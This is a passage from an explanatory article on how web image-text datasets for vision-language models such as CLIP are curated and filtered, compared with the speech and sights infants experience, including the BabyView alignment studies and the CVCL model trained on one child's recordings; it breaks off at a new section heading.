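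Other features of the tests favour children. Experimenters choose words that children are likely to know, while a model trained on one family's recordings may never have encountered them. Machine-DevBench, described on Meta's *Leaderboard*, avoids this by drawing its words from each model's own training data. DevBench's grammar test uses cartoons, whereas CLIP learned mostly from photographs, so Tan and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on how closely models resemble people. They add that children as young as two can learn from drawings of objects and apply what they know to them, so a model's trouble with cartoons may itself be a difference in how models and children learn.

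Children and models can also reach the same answer in different ways. A child can trace a maze with her finger, while a text-generating model has to describe its route in words. Chen and colleagues had image-generating models draw their answers, but the best scored only 18.3% on a slightly different set of questions.

The largest models know far more words than any child does, including words like "typewriter" and "asparagus", but this doesn't make them efficient learners. The size of the efficiency gap can also change with the level of ability being compared. On DevBench's two-picture test, ViLT matched toddlers after training on 4.1 million captioned images. That number is within the range of 1.2 to 5.4 million utterances estimated earlier for children in the Princeton homes, although it leaves out the photographs used to train ViLT's image network beforehand. The difference in the number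 of examples is therefore small for this easy test, and ViLT's remaining advantage may come from how well captions describe their images. On the four-picture test, CLIP-large had about a hundred times as many images as ViLT and still fell short of the human pattern.

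## How are web image-text datasets curated, and what does curation add?

Curation means choosing, filtering, balancing or rewriting data before a model trains on it, and it largely determines how well captions describe their images. If much of what vision-language models can do comes from curation, the number of image-text pairs understates what went into training them.

### From web page to training pair

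Most captions in web datasets begin as alt text, the description that a page's author attaches to an image for people who can't see it. To build *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for image tags with alt text and downloaded the images. Much of this text is useless as a description. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) gives the examples "Certified pre-owned 2018" and "~product.metadata.name~", an unfilled template. Radford and colleagues considered using an existing collection of 100 million photos, but many had camera file names for titles, and only 15 million had a title or description in ordinary English.

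Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, started with about 88 billion image addresses and their alt texts. They tried to download around 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. Removing unsafe material left 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of test images left 13.1 billion. They then randomly selected a pool of 12.8 billion, without yet having checked whether any caption matched its image. Such pools also shrink over time. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which has an AI agent design the filter, could recover only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in DataComp's smallest pool because the other links no longer worked.

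Researchers usually judge a dataset by training a model on it and measuring the model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Without having trained on ImageNet's labels, the model matches each photograph to one of 1,000 category names, so random guessing scores 0.1%.

Even crude rules raise this score. Gadre and colleagues kept only English captions of more than two words and five characters, and dropped images that were very small or very elongated. These rules discarded three quarters of a pool of 1.28 billion pairs and raised accuracy from 45.9% to 51.6%. Such rules also discard good examples. LAION-400M dropped any text shorter than five characters, which would have excluded a photograph captioned "ball", even though that pair would be an excellent way to teach a toddler the word.

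### CLIP's query list and the cap

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data and described its method in a few sentences. The team searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, reconstructed the procedure and called the result MetaCLIP. Their list has four parts:

| Source of entries | Number |
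|---|---|
| Words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia | 251,465 |
| Two-word phrases whose words occur together unusually often | 100,646 |
| Entries in WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning | 86,654 |
| Titles of frequently viewed Wikipedia articles | 61,235 |

Without analyzing the images, a program then drops every image-text pair whose alt text contains no entry as a substring. This removes about half of all English pairs, including many whose alt text consists of dates or serial numbers.

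The surviving pool held 1.6 billion pairs with 5.6 billion matches, about 3.5 per text. The matches were spread unevenly across entries. "Of" had 120 million and "photo" had 54 million, while 114,000 entries had none. Only 16,000 entries had more than 20,000 matches each, but they accounted for about 95% of the total.

MetaCLIP evens this out by sampling. If entry *e* has $n_e$ matches and the cap is *t* = 20,000, each match is drawn with probability $p_e$, and a pair enters the dataset if at least one of its matches is drawn:

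$$p_e = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{n_e}\right), \qquad P(\text{keep}) = 1 - \prod_{e \,\in\, \text{text}} (1 - p_e)$$

The probability is about 1 in 2,700 for "photo" and 1 in 6,000 for "of". A text that matches only those two entries has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of entering the dataset. If the text also names an animal whose entry has fewer than 20,000 matches, the image-text pair is certain to enter. Longer, more specific captions therefore have a better chance than "untitled photo".

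The cap flattens the distribution by limiting common entries and leaving rare ones alone. Before sampling, "photo" has 10,800 times as many matches as an entry with 5,000, but afterwards it has only four times as many draws. The 16,000 common entries contribute at most 320 million draws, while the rest keep all of their roughly 250 million matches. This raises the rarer entries' share from about 5% to about 44%. The final dataset has only about 400 million pairs because many are drawn more than once.

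Xu and colleagues trained the same small image encoder on each version of the data, always for 12.8 billion examples including repeats.

| Training data | Different pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web pairs, all languages | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| Raw English pairs | 400 million | 57.4% |
| English pairs that match the list | 400 million | 60.8% |
| All matching pairs, no cap | 1.6 billion | 61.9% |
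| Matching pairs with the cap (MetaCLIP) | 400 million | 65.5% |
| CLIP's original data | 400 million | 63.4% |

The cap contributed more than either the English filter or the list. A model trained without it on four times as many different pairs scored 3.6 points lower, because most of its training was on a few common words. A toddler's experience is more like the uncapped pool, since a few objects dominate her view.

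*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to over 300 languages. The English filter had been discarding more than half of the web's image-text pairs. The new version gives each language its own list of entries and its own cap, set so that rare entries supply 6% of the matches. A small model reached 61.1% accuracy on ImageNet with English's cap applied to every language, and 64.7% with separate caps.

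Adding non-English data raised a large model's ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%, and its accuracy at recognising landmarks around the world from 52.8% to 69.0%. But the model also trained on 2.3 times as many examples, so that the number of English ones wouldn't shrink. Without the extra training, its ImageNet accuracy fell to 79.5%, and a smaller model lost accuracy even with the extra training. The large model's landmark accuracy still reached 65.8% without extra training, so most of the landmark gain came from the data.

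### Filtering by similarity

LAION's creators filtered the pairs with a trained model, CLIP. They computed embeddings for each image and its alt text and dropped every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. In the earlier ball example, this filter would keep "Throw me the ball", at 0.30, and delete the remarks about the banana and Grandma. *LAION-5B* (2022) scaled the approach to 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

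DataComp tested filtering methods by fixing the model, the training code and the number of examples processed, and varying only which pairs from the pool the model trained on. Keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity worked better than keeping more or fewer. Random subsets never beat the full pool, so the benefit came from the choice of pairs rather than the smaller dataset. On the smallest pool, filtering by similarity alone raised accuracy from 2.5% without filtering to 5.1%. On the three larger pools, it was better to also require that the image resemble something in ImageNet. This combined filter raised accuracy from 17.6% to 29.7%, from 45.9% to 63.1% and from 72.3% to 79.2%, but did worse than similarity alone on the smallest pool.

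*What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) finds that once a similarity filter has removed the obvious mismatches, raising its threshold no longer selects captions that teach a model about attributes and relations. A caption such as "a dog under a red table" can score well just because the image contains a dog. The paper's method replaces phrases with made-up words, measures how much the similarity score changes, and gives priority to captions in which each phrase affects the score. On a collection of a few million pairs, a model trained on the half chosen this way scored 1.91 points higher on a test of relations than one trained on the full collection, and 1.00 point higher than one trained on a similarity-filtered half.

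### Learned filters

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a network to choose training data. They started from CLIP's weights and continued training on 357 million image-text pairs with captions that people had checked. They then fine-tuned the network on two sets of photographs with human-written captions and on ImageNet. They used the network to score DataComp's 12.8 billion pairs and trained a new model from scratch on the top 15%.

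A model's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well it filters data. Fang and colleagues found a model with ImageNet accuracy about 30% below CLIP's that filtered just as well. Clean training data mattered much more. When they replaced a growing share of a filter's 10 million fairly clean training pairs with raw web data, the filter's own accuracy declined steadily. The data it selected got much worse after even a small replacement, and eventually was only slightly better than unfiltered data. This is probably because a filter has to recognise mismatched pairs, and a network trained on them learns to rate them as matches.

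All the models in the table have the same larger encoder and the same 12.8 billion training examples. The last column shows the average score on 38 tests, including ImageNet.

| Training data | Different pairs | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp pool, unfiltered | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION's English pairs | 2.3 billion | 73.1% | 60.1% |
| CLIP's original data | 0.4 billion | 75.5% | 61.7% |
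| DataComp pool, top 30% by similarity | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| DataComp pool, similarity and image filter | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| DataComp pool, learned filter | about 2 billion | 81.4% | 66.9% |

Training on CLIP's 400 million pairs gave a higher ImageNet score than training on 32 times as many unfiltered pairs. The two best filters used ImageNet to choose pairs, which inflates their ImageNet scores. The average scores are a fairer measure, and the best filter raised the average by 4.8 points.

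### Rewriting the captions

Curators can also keep an image and change its text. Conceptual Captions, an early collection of 3.3 million pairs, replaced specific terms such as people's names with more general ones (*From Pixels to Prompts*). *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (2023) used a language model to rewrite captions, given 16 examples of original captions and their rewrites. People wrote one set of examples, and chatbots wrote others.

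Current pipelines combine several of these steps. *TuringViT* (2026) takes images from DataComp's and LAION's already filtered collections, discards poor ones and generates new captions. It then compares each image-caption pair with a shared pool of other candidates instead of using a fixed similarity threshold. The resulting dataset may contain none of the alt text that the web pages' authors wrote. The new captions still depend indirectly on human-written captions, which were used to train the captioning and scoring models.

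### What more pairs still buy

Curation doesn't make quantity irrelevant. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared models' accuracy on a concept with how often the concept appeared in their training data. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Increasing the number of training examples of a concept from 100 to 1,000 improves accuracy about as much as increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000. Accuracy was lowest for concepts that never appeared in training, so some apparent zero-shot ability is recognition of concepts the model has already seen.

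This logarithmic relation would explain why MetaCLIP's cap works. The benefit of one more example is proportional to 1/*f*, where *f* is the number of examples a concept already has, so it helps a concept with 100 examples a hundred times as much as one with 10,000. The base-10 logarithms of those two counts add up to 6. Dividing the same 10,100 examples equally between the two concepts raises the sum to about 7.4. Such balance helps on ImageNet because every category has equal weight, whether it is a common object or a rare bird.

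Xu and colleagues' larger datasets allow a more direct test, because the models and the amount of training were the same. One dataset had a billion pairs and a cap of 20,000, and the other had 2.5 billion and a cap of 170,000, so most of its additional pairs contained common entries. With the small encoder, the two models scored nearly the same on ImageNet (67.3% and 67.6%), but the one trained on the smaller dataset identified bird species more accurately (71.4% against 67.8%). *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) investigates why CLIP is as robust as it is to such uneven data.

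In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested how far the gains from more data extend. They trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion different image-text pairs, and every model processed 100 billion examples in total. The first tenfold increase raised a large model's ImageNet accuracy from 70.4% to 74.4%, but the second raised it only to 75.1%. Across the standard tests, the second increase made no significant difference. But accuracy at identifying where in the world a household photograph was taken rose from 35.4% to 40.9% with the first increase and to 46.3% with the second.

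The logarithmic relation therefore seems to flatten for things that are common on the web and to hold longer for rare ones. Since the amount of training was fixed, the larger datasets added variety without adding exposures. Wang and colleagues also found that filtering with CLIP reduces cultural diversity, even when the starting dataset is larger. A filter can improve the average score and still discard the rare material that gives large datasets their remaining advantage. Filtering for English has a similar drawback. According to *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), adding translated captions from other languages helps on most vision tasks, even those centred on the English-speaking world.

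Children's word recognition also improves roughly with the logarithm of age, as Frank and colleagues found, so both children and models show diminishing returns. They differ in how much they can do after a given number of examples, and careful selection can considerably reduce the number a model needs. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) reported 61.5% accuracy on ImageNet for a model trained on 33 million image-text pairs, which were gathered using a database of entities and their relations. CLIP reached 63.4% with an encoder of the same size, 12 times as many pairs and about 22 times as much computation.

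Even curated data gives weak results on this test when there are only as many pairs as a child hears utterances. A model trained on the best 3.8 million pairs in DataComp's smallest pool scored 5.1%, although it also trained very briefly. In *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024), models trained on half of Conceptual Captions, or about 1.6 million pairs, scored 11.5% without balancing, 12.9% with MetaCLIP's method and 13.4% with the paper's own. A toddler would also do badly at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, so these scores don't measure the data efficiency gap itself. They do suggest that filtering and balancing alone won't produce a capable model from so few web pairs.

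### Selected images without captions

Curation changes both the images and the text, so better results could come from either. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) separated the two effects by training CLIP models on MetaCLIP data and self-supervised models on the same images without the captions. The self-supervised models improved more than CLIP as the models and datasets grew, and eventually matched it on standard vision tests and as encoders in systems that answer questions about images.

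An earlier comparison, *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), found that neither training with captions nor training on images alone was better overall. Captions helped when there were enough of them and they described their images well and consistently. In some settings, no number of additional images could make up for missing captions, while in others captions did harm. Together, the two results suggest that captions are a useful shortcut to good visual features, but that a large enough model can learn such features from images alone.

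The images in the 2025 experiment were still curated. MetaCLIP had selected each one because it appeared with matching text, and the cap had spread the images across hundreds of thousands of concepts. Footage from a child's camera lacks that spread, which may partly explain why Long and colleagues' self-supervised network learned so much less from BabyView than from ImageNet.

### The human labour in a dataset

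A caption records a person's decision about what matters in a picture. Someone who writes "Grandma's first camel ride" has picked out two participants and an event and ignored the sky, the fence and the car park. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) reports that people who describe the same images in different languages mention different concepts. If writing an alt text takes ten seconds, writing 400 million takes about 1.1 million hours, or 550 years of full-time work. This is a rough estimate, since software produces some alt text.

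Training a filter on clean captions can pass this human judgment on to a dataset that doesn't contain those captions. Fang and colleagues got better results from training the filter on the 357 million checked pairs than from putting the pairs in the final dataset. With a medium-sized encoder, adding them to data filtered by CLIP gave 70.6% on ImageNet, while using them only to train the filter gave 72.9%. Fine-tuning the filter on the captioned photographs and ImageNet raised this to 76.2%. With a larger encoder, adding the checked pairs to the data chosen by the fine-tuned filter made almost no difference (81.3% against 81.4%), apparently because the chosen data already provided most of the same benefit.

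A small amount of human labour can also improve filtering. *Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge* (2023), an entry in the DataComp competition, got a better filter by fine-tuning an existing model on MS-COCO, which has human-written captions for roughly 100,000 training photographs.

Researchers disagree about whether to describe this transfer as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Chuang and colleagues say that filtering with CLIP resembles distillation, but Fang and colleagues reject the term for their own method because the new models outperform the filter. Both points can be true, because the new model can surpass the filter by training on billions of pairs that the filter never trained on, while the choice of those pairs still depends on what the filter learned from people. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering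 for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) raises the harder question of whether filters work because they bring in outside knowledge or because they make better use of regularities already in the data. MetaCLIP filters without a trained model, but its list comes from Wikipedia and WordNet, which people wrote.

ALIGN, the model in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021), is the main counterexample to the importance of curation. It learned strong representations from raw alt text, without rebalancing the data or using an expert's list of concepts. Quantity can therefore make up for a lack of curation, although the people who wrote the alt text had still chosen what to mention.

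Human judgment shapes both kinds of data, since parents choose what to mention to a child. But no one removes the 70% of utterances that fit the scene least well, so the closest equivalent to what a child hears is a model's pool of data before filtering. DataComp's pool of 12.8 billion pairs is 2,400 to 10,700 times the number of utterances estimated for the Princeton children, while CLIP's selected pairs are 74 to 330 times that number.

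## How often do infants hear about what they are looking at?

In the American homes of 19 children, about one adult utterance in eight closely matched what the child's camera showed at that moment. This figure comes from *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, which covers 325 hours of speech from BabyView. The children were 5 to 36 months old, and their families spoke only English.

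### Scoring each utterance

The researchers used CLIP to compare each transcribed utterance with the video frames recorded during it, sampled at one frame per second. The utterance's score was its highest cosine similarity with any of those frames. If a parent takes three seconds to ask about a ball and the ball is in view for only one of those seconds, the frame with the ball sets the score. An utterance counted as highly aligned if it scored at least about 0.24, a cut-off that Vong and Lake had used before.

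On average, 12.64% of adult utterances were highly aligned. The share stayed below 20% for most children at almost every age, but it varied between families, from around 8% to around 16%.

High-scoring utterances, such as "There's your green chair", "Don't bite your toys" and "Cornflakes", tended to mention a concrete object in view. Many low-scoring ones were about absent things, like the cows a child would see on a trip to Ohio, or were part of a conversation between adults. Some scores were misleading. For example, "Should I get you a fork?" scored fairly high in a kitchen with no fork in sight, apparently because forks are usually found in kitchens.

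To check the scores against human judgment, the team recruited 80 adults and gave them 732 pairs of frames and utterances. Some read an utterance and chose among four frames, and the others saw a frame and chose among four utterances. The adults did better on pairs with higher CLIP scores. The fitted curve puts their accuracy at about 28% for a score of 0.20 (barely above chance), 50% for 0.25 and 72% for 0.30.

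"Highly aligned" is therefore a modest standard. At the cut-off, a stranger choosing among four options would be wrong more than half the time. LAION's filter used a stricter threshold of 0.3.

The share of highly aligned utterances was about four percentage points higher for adults' speech than for the recorded child's own. Longer utterances, such as "Here are your blue shorts with the dinosaurs", had higher alignment scores than short ones like "Hi baby". Part of that difference may come from the scoring method, because a longer utterance spans more frames, giving it more chances of a good match. Utterances containing concrete or common words also scored higher, but the effects were tiny. One more unit of concreteness raised a word's average score by 0.0016.

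The researchers had expected alignment to fall as children grew older and adults talked more about feelings and absent objects. They found that alignment declined slightly for long utterances but showed no clear trend overall.

### Scoring a whole dataset

A cut-off is awkward for comparing different kinds of data, because CLIP may give caption-like text higher scores regardless of what is in the picture. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the similarity of every true image-text pair in each dataset, then shuffling the texts within that dataset at random and computing the similarities again. The true pairs should score higher than the shuffled ones only if the words describe the images.

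The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two sets of scores are:

$$\mathcal{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here *P* is the distribution of $\cos(c_i, v_i)$, the similarity between text *i* and its own image, and *Q* is the distribution of $\cos(c_{\pi(i)}, v_i)$, where π shuffles the texts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which DevBench also uses. With base-2 logarithms, the score is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

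The team applied this to four datasets. Ego4D contains video from cameras worn by adults, and HowTo is a sample of instructional videos. COCO-MC combines photographs and human-written captions from MS-COCO with extra web images that match those captions. The last column uses Perception Encoder, a newer model related to CLIP that was also trained on video.

| Dataset | Words per utterance or caption | Score with CLIP | Score with Perception Encoder |
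|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView (infants) | 5 | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| Ego4D (adults) | 4 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| HowTo (instructional video) | 13 | 0.193 | 0.418 |
| COCO-MC (captioned photographs) | 10 | 0.916 | 0.969 |

The captioned photographs score about 76 times as high as the infant video with CLIP, but only about 16 times as high with Perception Encoder. One reason may be that the team compared CLIP's embedding of each frame with the whole utterance, but averaged eight frames from the clip first for Perception Encoder. The small difference in alignment between infants' and adults' video means little, because which one scores higher depends on the model. With both models, everyday video scores far below instructional video, where people explain what they are doing as they do it.

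A score of 0.012 can be compatible with 12.6% of utterances being highly aligned. Suppose every pair scores either "high" or "low". If 12.6% of true pairs score high and no shuffled pair does, the divergence is 0.066. If 5% of shuffled pairs also score high by chance, it drops to 0.013. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how a minority of well-matched utterances can have little effect on a measure of the whole dataset. The 12.6% figure also does not correct for utterances that would pass the cut-off with a random frame from the same home.

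### Limits of CLIP as a measure

CLIP was trained on captions, which differ from how parents talk. "You want it?" can be clear to a child reaching for a cup, but CLIP has only the words and the pixels. The transcripts also contain errors. Both problems complicate the finding that adults' speech is better aligned than children's, because adults' utterances may just be better transcribed and more like CLIP's training text.

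CLIP also crops each frame to its centre before encoding it. The crop can cut off the top and bottom of BabyView's tall frames, including a book on the child's lap. When the researchers tried ways of keeping the whole frame, accuracy on the matching test changed moderately.

The third problem is timing. A parent may say "Where's your ball?" two seconds before the ball appears. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes uncertainty in recordings like SAYCam's about both when the named object appears and where it is in a crowded scene. The object may be missing from the frame paired with its name but visible shortly before or after. The BabyView researchers suggest extending the window by about two seconds on either side of an utterance. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that pairing speech with individual frames may account for part of the weak alignment they measured.

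These problems mostly make alignment look weaker than it is. The human test supports this, since people began to do better than chance at lower CLIP scores than CLIP did on the same task, so CLIP gives low scores to some pairs that people can match.

Other errors, such as the absent fork, work in the opposite direction. Several of the highest-scoring frames showed a book page printed with the words a caregiver was reading aloud. CLIP can use those printed words as evidence of a match, but an infant can't read them and has only the illustration and the voice.

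Lin and colleagues repeated their comparison with three more scoring methods. In one, they asked a vision-language model whether a clip showed what the utterance described. In another, they had a model caption the clip, then used a text encoder to compare the caption with the utterance. The third used Perception Encoder after further training on such generated captions. All the methods scored everyday video close to randomly paired captions. Results for instructional video varied more between methods, from the level of photographs with a quarter of their captions shuffled to the level of those with three quarters shuffled.

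This agreement makes it unlikely that the low scores for infant video are a peculiarity of CLIP. But every method used only the frames recorded during the utterance, so none tested whether the missing object appeared a moment later.

### How many aligned pairs does a child get?

The share of aligned utterances allows a rough count of how many useful pairs a child receives. Ten million words is within the range transcribed in the Princeton homes, and BabyView utterances average five words:

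$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{5} \times 0.1264 \approx 250{,}000$$

A total of 250,000 aligned utterances works out to about 250 a day over the 990 days that the longest Princeton recordings covered, or one every two to three waking minutes. CLIP trained on 400 million image-text pairs, about 1,600 times the number of aligned utterances. The full Princeton range of 6 to 27 million words gives 150,000 to 680,000 aligned utterances, so CLIP had about 590 to 2,600 times as many pairs.

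The estimate counts all of CLIP's pairs as aligned, which is too many, because OpenAI selected them by the words in their text. In DataComp, filtering by image-text similarity worked best when it kept 30% of the pairs. If only 30% of CLIP's pairs were well aligned, the ratio would fall from 1,600 to about 480.

The count also leaves out the other seven eighths of the utterances a child hears. These still teach her which words occur together, and some refer to things she saw a moment ago. Gaze and pointing may also tell her what an utterance is about when the words don't. On the other hand, the rate of aligned utterances comes from recordings that parents chose to make, and the estimate applies it to everything people said near a child. If parents talk more about the surroundings when the camera is on, the true number of aligned utterances is lower.

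Nor are the 250,000 utterances about 250,000 different things. Many will be about the same cup.

### Faces and hands

What infants see changes considerably in the first year. Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016), in *From faces to hands*, analysed 143 hours of head-camera video from 34 infants aged one month to two years. According to the summary of this research in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, people are in view equally often at every age, but the parts of them that infants see change. Faces are in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour before three months, but only about six minutes near the first birthday. One- and two-year-olds mostly see other people's hands, which are touching an object in over 85% of the images that show them.

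Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, found a similar decline among 22 infants, from 15 minutes an hour for the youngest to five for the oldest. The faces were usually close, with both eyes visible, and belonged to only a few people, so a young infant gets many views of each. A review, *What have we learned about infant visual attention*, links the decline to movement, since carers hold young infants close, while older ones can sit up and move around.

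Nikolov and D'Souza (2026), in *Non-Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years*, recorded 29 children aged 2 to 30 months playing at home, with a camera whose view was about three times as tall as in the earlier studies. In the middle of the frame, faces became much rarer in early infancy and then slightly more common after the first birthday. In the top third, they became more common and then rarer again during the second year. Some of the faces missing from earlier recordings of toddlers may have been above the frame. The exact shape of these trends is uncertain because the study had about one child at each month of age and about an hour of video per child.

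Seeing hands on objects more often should make it easier for infants to match a word to a thing. But the alignment study's youngest infants were five months old, and most of the decline in faces comes before or soon after that age, so the study can't show whether alignment rose as hands replaced faces.

### A few objects, again and again

The objects in view are just as unevenly distributed. *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names* (Clerkin, Hart and colleagues, 2017) is based on video collected at 147 mealtimes from eight infants aged 8½ to 10½ months. Four adults each named up to five objects in each of 5,775 images, taken from the video at five-second intervals. They named 745 kinds of object, with a median of eight per image. Seven kinds accounted for 33% of all sightings, while over three quarters of the kinds appeared in 25 images or fewer.

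Infants also see the same individual objects repeatedly. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* found that, at a single meal, the cup or bowl an infant saw most often made up an average of 61% of her views of that category. The paper also cites a diary study of a boy whose experience of "duck" consisted mainly of a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Repeated views of the same object were a mixture of near-duplicates and quite different images, since a cup can look very different in the dishwasher than on the table. In the paper's experiments, small artificial training sets with a similar mixture helped models recognise new examples of a category.

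Infants at home also keep returning to the same kitchen and bed and repeating the same routines. *Characterizing young children's everyday activities using video question-answering models* suggests that such regularities help children learn. For example, a child who rarely sees a pomegranate may still benefit from knowing what usually happens at meals.

Yang and colleagues found that children in BabyView saw many categories, especially animals, most often as depictions, such as pictures or toys. Images of different animals from the children's view grouped together more strongly than standard photographs of the same animals did, despite the clutter and odd angles. The same was true of foods. What a child sees might therefore make it easier to learn that a giraffe is an animal, even if she gets few good views of giraffes.

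Clerkin and colleagues propose that this repetition makes word learning easier, because an infant who can recognise only a few objects in a cluttered kitchen has fewer candidates for what a new word means. In support of this, the 15 most frequent objects in their images, including tables, shirts, chairs and bowls, all had names that at least half of 16-month-olds understand. But repetition doesn't explain most early words, since the median object with such a name appeared in only 0.47% of the images (about 27). For objects whose names children typically learn later, by 30 months, the median was 0.12%.

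A much larger count partly supports the proposal. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects*, ran an object detector over 3.16 million BabyView frames and compared how often each object appeared with the age at which half of children say its name. Children tended to learn the names of frequently seen objects earlier. But how often they saw an object did not help predict when they learned its name once the researchers accounted for how often people say the word and how concrete it is.

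That result doesn't rule out a benefit from seeing an object often. About 29% of the detector's detections were wrong in a hand-checked sample, and the word-learning ages came from children outside the recordings. The correlation between how often an object appeared and how often people said its name was only 0.19. The paper cites earlier work showing that people rarely name some of the objects that are nearly always in an infant's view, so counting how often infants see an object can't replace counting how often they hear it named while they see it.

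## Can a model learn words from the recordings of a single child?

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a learner could pick up words from what a child sees and hears. They trained a small vision-language model on 61 hours of recordings from Sam, one of the three SAYCam children. Given a word and four frames from Sam's video, the model picked the right frame 61.6% of the time.

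The model, called CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), implements a simple theory of word learning, in which children learn what "ball" means from the sights that repeatedly occur with the word. Other theories add built-in assumptions, such as that different words have different meanings, or an ability to work out what a speaker intends, but CVCL has neither.

### How CVCL was trained

Sam was between 6 and 25 months old when his family made the recordings. Human transcribers wrote out the speech, and the team kept about 37,500 utterances addressed to Sam, or 225,000 words. Each utterance came with around 16 video frames from the same moment, for a total of 600,000.

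The team first trained an image encoder on Sam's video without any words, then froze it except for a final layer that turns its output into an embedding of 512 numbers. CVCL then learned an embedding for every word in the transcripts and represented each utterance by the average of its words' embeddings. This ignores word order, so "the dog chased the ball" and "the ball chased the dog" get the same embedding. Training used a contrastive loss like CLIP's, with batches of eight and one randomly chosen frame per utterance, for up to 400 passes through the utterances.

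These choices had little effect on accuracy, which was 58.9% with a language network that accounts for word order, 59.3% when each utterance was paired with a single frame, and 58.3% when the image encoder was not pretrained.

### Sam's home and other people's objects

The main test used frames from Sam's video, labelled with 22 categories including balls, cribs and stairs. A second test used photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, much like the pictures infants see in laboratory experiments. It covered 64 categories whose names all occur in Sam's transcripts.

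| Model | Sam's frames | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL trained on shuffled pairs | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with an untrained image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled images | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Shuffling the pairs matched each utterance with frames from a different moment. The model then did no better than guessing, so CVCL's success came from the link between what people said and what was in view.

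On Sam's frames, CVCL came within about five percentage points of CLIP, which had trained on roughly 10,000 times as many image-text pairs. For 11 of the 22 categories, the two were within five points. But this test understates CLIP's ability. Some of its categories are ambiguous, and Vong and Lake note that CLIP also did poorly on "floor" and "hand". On clear photographs, CLIP was almost perfect, while CVCL was less than ten points above chance. CLIP's additional data let it recognise things in places it had never seen, which a test using images from one child's home hardly measures.

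A learner that knew some words perfectly and guessed at the rest would need to know about 11 of the 22 words to score 61.6%, and about 8 of the 64 to score 34.7% on the photographs. CVCL instead had partial knowledge of many more words. It got more than half the trials right for 16 of the 64 categories, and beat chance by a smaller margin for another 42. Some of the words were very rare in its training data. "Pizza", "kayak" and "desk" had three examples each, compared with 481 for "ball".

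The classifier in the table shows how much harder it is to learn from ordinary speech, which only loosely matches what the child sees, than from labels. It used the same frozen image encoder as CVCL but learned from labelled images instead of utterances. With 1% of the labelled frames, it reached 65.9%, slightly better than CVCL. From the numbers of examples, Vong and colleagues estimate that one label is worth at least seven naturally occurring uses of a word.

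### Hands and sand

CVCL failed on "hand" because the adults mostly said the word while Sam was playing with sand. Both "hand" and "sand" therefore accompanied pictures of sand, and contrastive training lowers its loss by moving both words towards those pictures. Nothing in the method discourages two words from sharing a referent. A child who assumes that different words have different meanings would have a reason to look for another referent for "hand". Vong and colleagues didn't build this assumption into CVCL, but they suggest testing whether it helps.

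The model struggled with "toy" because toys look so different from one another. Categories whose frames varied more tended to have lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.48), while cars and cribs, which looked much the same each time, were easier. The model also failed on "room", scoring at or below chance, according to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher on the project, told the magazine that the model's strengths and weaknesses don't match the words children learn fastest.

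A word's single embedding could still match things that look different. The frames closest to "stairs" formed two groups, one of indoor wooden stairs and one of a blue set outdoors. The team also mapped which parts of a frame contributed most to a match. For "ball" and "car", these parts usually showed the object itself, but for "cat" and "paper" they were sometimes elsewhere in the frame. Some correct answers may therefore have depended on the surroundings, such as a place where the cat often sat.

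### Three children and three architectures

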